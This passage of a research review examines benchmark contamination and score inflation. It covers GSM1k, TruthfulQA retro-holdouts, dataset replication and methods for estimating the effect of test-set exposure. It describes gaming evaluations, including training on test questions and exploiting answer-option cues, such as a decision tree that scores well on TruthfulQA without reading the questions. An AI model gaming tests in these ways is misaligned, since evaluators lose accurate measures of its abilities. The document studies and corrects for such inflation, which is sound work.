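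### The release of GSM1k and the test of its sameness

Zhang and colleagues at first published only 50 of the problems. They promised to release the rest by the end of 2025, or earlier if open models reached 95% accuracy, and in the latest version of the paper they moved the deadline forward to June 2025. They appear to have released the problems early, as co-author Jeff Da uploaded a test set of more than 1,000 problems to Scale AI's public *gsm1k* dataset on Hugging Face around March 2025. The team had promised the permissive MIT licence, but the licence field in the dataset's description file is empty. Braun still described GSM1k as "not redistributable" in August 2026.

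GSM1k failed the standard set by Haimes and colleagues, who could compare only its 50 published problems with GSM8K's test set. The permutation values were 3.02% for GSM8K and 98.7% for the GSM1k problems, both outside the permitted range of 5% to 95%. BERT could also tell the two sets apart, by a small but statistically significant margin.

This is good evidence that the 50 problems differ from GSM8K in their text, but weaker evidence about the other 1,155, especially if Zhang's team did not choose the sample at random. Zhang and colleagues had already acknowledged that GSM1k and GSM8K were "not identically distributed". Retro-Misconceptions passed these tests only after its writers had used them to revise it, which GSM1k's writers had no chance to do. The two results are also close, since Retro-Misconceptions' values lean in the same direction as GSM1k's and are only just inside the permitted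 range.

The failed test also doesn't explain why models score lower on GSM1k. It would do so only if the new problems were harder, and the available evidence weakly suggests they are easier. People solved a few more of them in the same time, and several Claude models scored higher on them than on GSM8K. If GSM1k is a little easier, the reported drops are too small. The text differences could still affect some models' scores, such as those of models that have adapted to GSM8K's phrasing. Braun recommends checking whether a classifier can separate GSM8K from GSM1k before comparing scores. Now that the full set is public, researchers can do this on all the problems.

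## Whether a score gap shows that the benchmark leaked

Haimes and colleagues argue from a score gap to its cause. Their argument has three premises:

1. The new questions come from the same distribution as the public ones.
2. The models never saw the new questions in training.
3. The gap is larger than chance would produce.

If all three hold, the only remaining difference between the sets is that one was public. Haimes and colleagues write that any significant gap "must be explained by some form of evaluation gaming", because they gave the old models the same questions, scored them the same way, and found no gap. This rules out a fault in the scoring, but the new questions could still be harder in a way that only affects strong models.

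The researchers also claim that confirmed inflation establishes that developers will game evaluations unless someone oversees them. This claim is weaker than it sounds because their definition of gaming includes accidents. A developer who unknowingly trained on a web page containing TruthfulQA would produce the same gap, so the gap is not evidence of intent.

The third premise is uncertain for most individual models because both sets are small. Even if a larger study confirmed the gap, exposure would not be the only possible cause.

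### Harder questions

Researchers in computer vision met this problem first. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original collection process. Accuracy fell by 3–15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11–14 on ImageNet. Let $a$ and $a'$ be a model's accuracy on the original and new test sets, and let $P$ and $P'$ be its accuracy over all the images that the two collection processes could have produced. Then

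$$a - a' = \underbrace{(a - P)}_{\text{adaptation to the test set}} + \underbrace{(P - P')}_{\text{different images}} + \underbrace{(P' - a')}_{\text{chance}}.$$

The new ImageNet set has 10,000 images, so chance accounts for about a percentage point of the drop at most. To test whether the rest came from adaptation to the old test set or from harder images, Recht's team compared many models from about a decade of research. Later models lost slightly less accuracy than earlier ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. If adaptation had caused the drop, later models should have lost more, because their developers had tuned them against the same test images for longer. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of their candidate images, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly.

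A careful imitation produced a gap nearly as large as the 16 points on Retro-Misconceptions, even though there was little sign that models had adapted to the original. The same check would be hard to run on the twenty language models, which all date from 2023 and 2024.

Recht's team had tried to prevent a difference in difficulty. For each image, they asked about ten crowd workers whether it showed the object in its label, and they chose new images so that the share who agreed matched the originals. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that this matching had caused much of the drop. Ten votes give only a noisy estimate of that share, and the pool of candidate images was generally worse than ImageNet, so a candidate with nine votes out of ten was often a mediocre image that had scored high by chance.

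Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of rigged coins that always land heads. If you flip every coin ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand lands heads each time. Its record then matches a rigged coin's, but in another ten flips it would almost certainly land tails at least once. When they showed each image to 40 new workers, agreement averaged 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, although the new ones had been 2 points ahead in the first measurement. After they corrected for this, only 3.6 of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy remained unexplained. They could not tell whether adaptation or some other difference between the images caused the rest.

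The hackathon team made a similar mistake when it dropped GPT-4's questions until davinci-002 scored the same on both sets. The remaining questions were still much too easy for GPT-3.5. Retro-Misconceptions could have the opposite error. If the first drafts were too hard and the writers revised them until the old models' scores agreed, the finished set may still be harder than those scores suggest. One could check this by running the finished set on an old model that wasn't used in the revisions, just as Engstrom's team asked new workers. GPT-J, which Lin and colleagues tested in 2021, would be suitable.

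There is some reason to think the drafts were too hard. Recht's team worried that the original benchmarks had used up the easier images in their sources, so it kept its new sets small, about 3% of the size of CIFAR-10 and under 1% of ImageNet. Retro-Misconceptions is probably about as large as its target, so its writers may have had to use more obscure misconceptions than TruthfulQA did.

A misconception's popularity could also affect old and modern models differently. Old models repeated popular falsehoods because people often write them, so less popular falsehoods might mislead them less. Modern models were trained on many pages that debunk popular falsehoods, but fewer that debunk the rest. If the new questions cover less popular misconceptions, they could be harder for modern models but not for old ones, even if neither were trained on TruthfulQA. This is speculative, but one could test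 it by counting how often web pages discuss the misconceptions in each set.

Even rewording a question can change how hard it is. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared models on original and reworded versions of four benchmarks, including HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely ending for a passage. On HellaSwag, models they treated as clean scored about 21 points lower on the reworded version, a gap as large as that of models deliberately trained on the test. The rewording made the items harder for every model. Xiao and Cheng therefore subtract a clean model's gap from other models' gaps.

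### Answering from the options alone

The two sets might also differ in how easily the correct answer can be guessed from the options alone. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory get 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions, compared with about 22% for random guessing. An implementation that used a language model to judge the options got 66.6%.

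The tree uses two rules. The first eliminates any option that implies another, since only one can be correct. For example, one question asks whether water can be turned into wine. If "Yes, Jesus turned water into wine" were correct, "Yes, water can be turned into wine" would be too, so the option about Jesus must be wrong. The second rule picks the odd one out, because TruthfulQA often lists several versions of the same falsehood, and the true answer looks different from all of them.

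TruthfulQA's creators replied in January 2025 that models did not seem to exploit these shortcuts much, but still released a safer version with two options per question. Their evidence was that nearly all models scored higher with two options. They argued that capable models should have done better on the longer lists if the extra options had helped them find the answer.

This evidence is fairly weak, because guessing also works better with two options. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest will score 80% with two options and 68% with five. If it can use the wording to narrow five options to three, it will score 73% on the five-option version, which is still lower than its two-option score even though it is exploiting the shortcut.

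The two-option version has its own cues. About 25% of its true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. In September 2026, researchers fitted a simple classifier to six features of an answer's wording, including length, hedging and negations. It distinguished true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy without using the questions.

These shortcuts affect benchmark inflation only if they work better on one set than on the other. Suppose a model knows 70% of the answers in each set. If the model can work out half of the remaining answers from the options in the public set but only a quarter in the new one, it scores 85% and 77.5%. The 7.5-point gap is close to the 8.5 points reported for Mistral 7B, even though this model had no exposure to the public set. Elimination is possible because Haimes and colleagues list all the options in their prompt.

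The people who wrote the new questions noticed that TruthfulQA often offers several very similar options, and they used such patterns as a guide, so the new set probably allows some elimination too. Nobody appears to have tested whether it allows as much as TruthfulQA does. The old models were probably too weak to eliminate options this way, so their equal scores are little evidence that the two sets are alike in this respect. Running the decision tree and the six-feature classifier on both sets would largely settle whether they are.

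If the retro-holdout copied the cues perfectly, the comparison could miss a real effect of exposure. A model might learn from TruthfulQA itself that answers beginning with "No" tend to be right, and this habit would raise its score on both sets.

### When the gap is too small

The second premise may fail even though nobody had published the new questions, because training data can contain close equivalents of them, a problem called soft contamination. In 2026, researchers searched a sample of the public training data for the open model Olmo 3. They found an equivalent for every problem in the programming benchmark MBPP and for 76% of those in CodeForces. Such equivalents can arise without anyone copying the benchmark. Retro-Misconceptions uses facts that were already public, so modern models have probably been trained on text about many of them. If this raises scores on the new set, measured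 inflation will be too low.

A leak can also help a model answer questions it has not seen in any form. The same researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on a dataset in which 5% of the examples were reworded problems from one half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles. On that half, the model's accuracy was 16.9 points higher than that of a model trained on clean data. On the other half, it was 11.4 points higher. Comparing the two halves would therefore show only 5.5 points of inflation, about a third of the true effect. The model did not improve on a similar benchmark of detective puzzles, so it hadn't simply become better at reasoning.

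MuSR was split in half at random, so even a true holdout would not have revealed most of this effect. Trivia questions may be less vulnerable, because learning the answer to one rarely helps with another. But a general habit of choosing sceptical answers would carry over to new questions.

Retro-holdouts have an advantage over audits that only reword the public questions. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) trained four models on some of the problems in the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the exact wording and by 19 points on rewordings that the models had never seen, so an audit that compares the two would find only the 6-point difference. A retro-holdout asks about different facts, so memorising the answer to a public question doesn't help a model on the new set.

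Some leaks don't spread this way. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models from scratch on data with up to 3,162 copies of the mathematics benchmark MATH. Ten copies or fewer barely changed the scores, while about a hundred raised them sharply. When they reworded the problems, the gains disappeared. These models had at most 344 million parameters and could solve almost no MATH problems without memorising them, so a more capable model might have learned something more general from the same text.

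### Other ways to estimate the effect of exposure

In *ConStat*, an older method, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) avoid assuming equal difficulty, which they call "a very strong assumption that is rarely true". They run about twenty reference models on a public benchmark and a similar new one, then fit a curve that predicts the public score from the new score. In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the new benchmark, and the curve predicts that it will score 37% on the public one. The model actually scores 72% on the public benchmark, so they estimate 35 points of inflation. If the new questions are harder for every model, the curve shifts to account for this.

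The method works only if the reference models are mostly uncontaminated. If their scores are all inflated by the same amount, the curve includes that inflation too. On the twenty models tested on Retro-Misconceptions, the method could show which scores are unusually inflated, but not whether all of them are inflated. Shared inflation matters less to someone who only wants to rank models. Xiao and Cheng found a correlation of 0.997 between the rankings of 47 public models on original and reworded questions.

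Opoku and Banahene estimate the effect of rewording from private control questions that no model can have seen. They subtract this effect from the gap on the public benchmark and add a margin for possible differences between the controls and the benchmark. In the retro-holdout, the old models play a similar role. If the gaps of GPT-3.5 (13.1 points) and Davinci-002 (3.3 points) each have a standard error of about 8 points, the 9.8-point difference between them has a 95% margin of about 22 points, so it is well within the range of chance. The real margin may be smaller because both models answered the same questions, but it would also have to allow for the possibility that a weak old model is a poor guide to a strong new one.

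Developers can do better because they control the training. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers deliberately add a few randomly chosen test questions. They can then learn how a memorised question looks to the model, and estimate the probability that it has memorised any other question. Suppose a model answers a question correctly, there is an 80% chance that it memorised the answer, and it would otherwise have had a 50% chance of getting it right. The corrected score for this question is

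$$0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.6$$

instead of 1. About ten added questions were enough to calibrate a simple predictor of memorisation. But these predictors did little better than guessing when the training data contained a question only once, and estimating what the model would have answered otherwise took much more data.

Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, measured the effect of exposure in a randomised experiment. Each of 2,048 new programming tasks had four possible answers, and nothing in the task revealed which was correct. Singh trained two versions of a model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks. For each task, Singh compared the version that had been trained on the answer with the version that had not, so differences in difficulty between tasks could not explain the result. Across two models and two programming languages, exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7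 points, and the effect remained when Singh reworded the tasks. The experiment requires new tasks and a model that the researcher can train. It does not show how much exposure contributed to GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA.

A retro-holdout requires only a finished model's answers, so outsiders can use it on commercial models. Comparing questions from before and after a model's training cutoff also requires only answers, but the result depends heavily on how the questions are written. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) found in *Test of Time* that questions written by a language model showed a very different pattern over time from fill-in-the-blank questions based on the same material. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, simple rewriting by a language model removed the drop in accuracy after the cutoff, so a benchmark can have leaked without producing a gap.

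Some models' outputs give more direct evidence of a leak. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. After answering a test question, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often went on to write other questions from the same test, with their answers. It reproduced 96% of the programming benchmark HumanEval and 85% of the science benchmark OpenBookQA. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

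Reproducing long passages word for word is much stronger evidence of exposure than a score gap, because a model can't do it by guessing, but it doesn't show how much exposure raised the scores. Counting every reproduced question as wrong lowers ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks by 16.6 points and DeepSeek's by 1.5. This correction is harsh, since a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised. But it moves ERNIE from first to last of the four models, so the stable rankings that Xiao and Cheng found among older models may not hold for newer ones.

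### Scope, cost and expiry

Haimes and colleagues released a retro-holdout for only one category of one benchmark. They reasonably argue that a single clear case is enough to establish that gaming occurs, but one case can't show how common or how large inflation is elsewhere. They designed the method for any text dataset with known answers, but acknowledge that they can't yet guarantee it works on other datasets.

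The main cost is human labour. Testing a model cost between $1 and $50, whereas people had to research, write and repeatedly revise every question. Haimes and colleagues suggest that language models could do some of this work. That would make larger sets affordable, but the questions could be too easy, as they were when GPT-4 wrote them at the hackathon.

The finished test set is also no longer reliable for models trained on data from January 2024 or later, because they may have seen the new questions, and that would shrink the score gap. Keeping the questions private would have delayed this problem, but then outsiders could not have checked them.

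Haimes and colleagues propose that benchmark makers instead keep part of each new benchmark private from the start, regularly compare scores on the two parts, and retire the benchmark once they find significant inflation. If the makers chose the private part at random, they would not need to write questions that imitate the public ones or test whether the two sets are alike. If Lin and colleagues had withheld half of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, the standard error of the gap between public and private scores would be about 2.8 points for a model with 80% accuracy, so a gap of 6 points would be significant.

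The benchmark's makers would have to run these comparisons themselves for as long as it was in use, and Haimes and colleagues note that no platform makes this easy. Testing a commercial model also means sending the private questions to its developer's servers, so the makers would need an assurance that the developer won't train on them.
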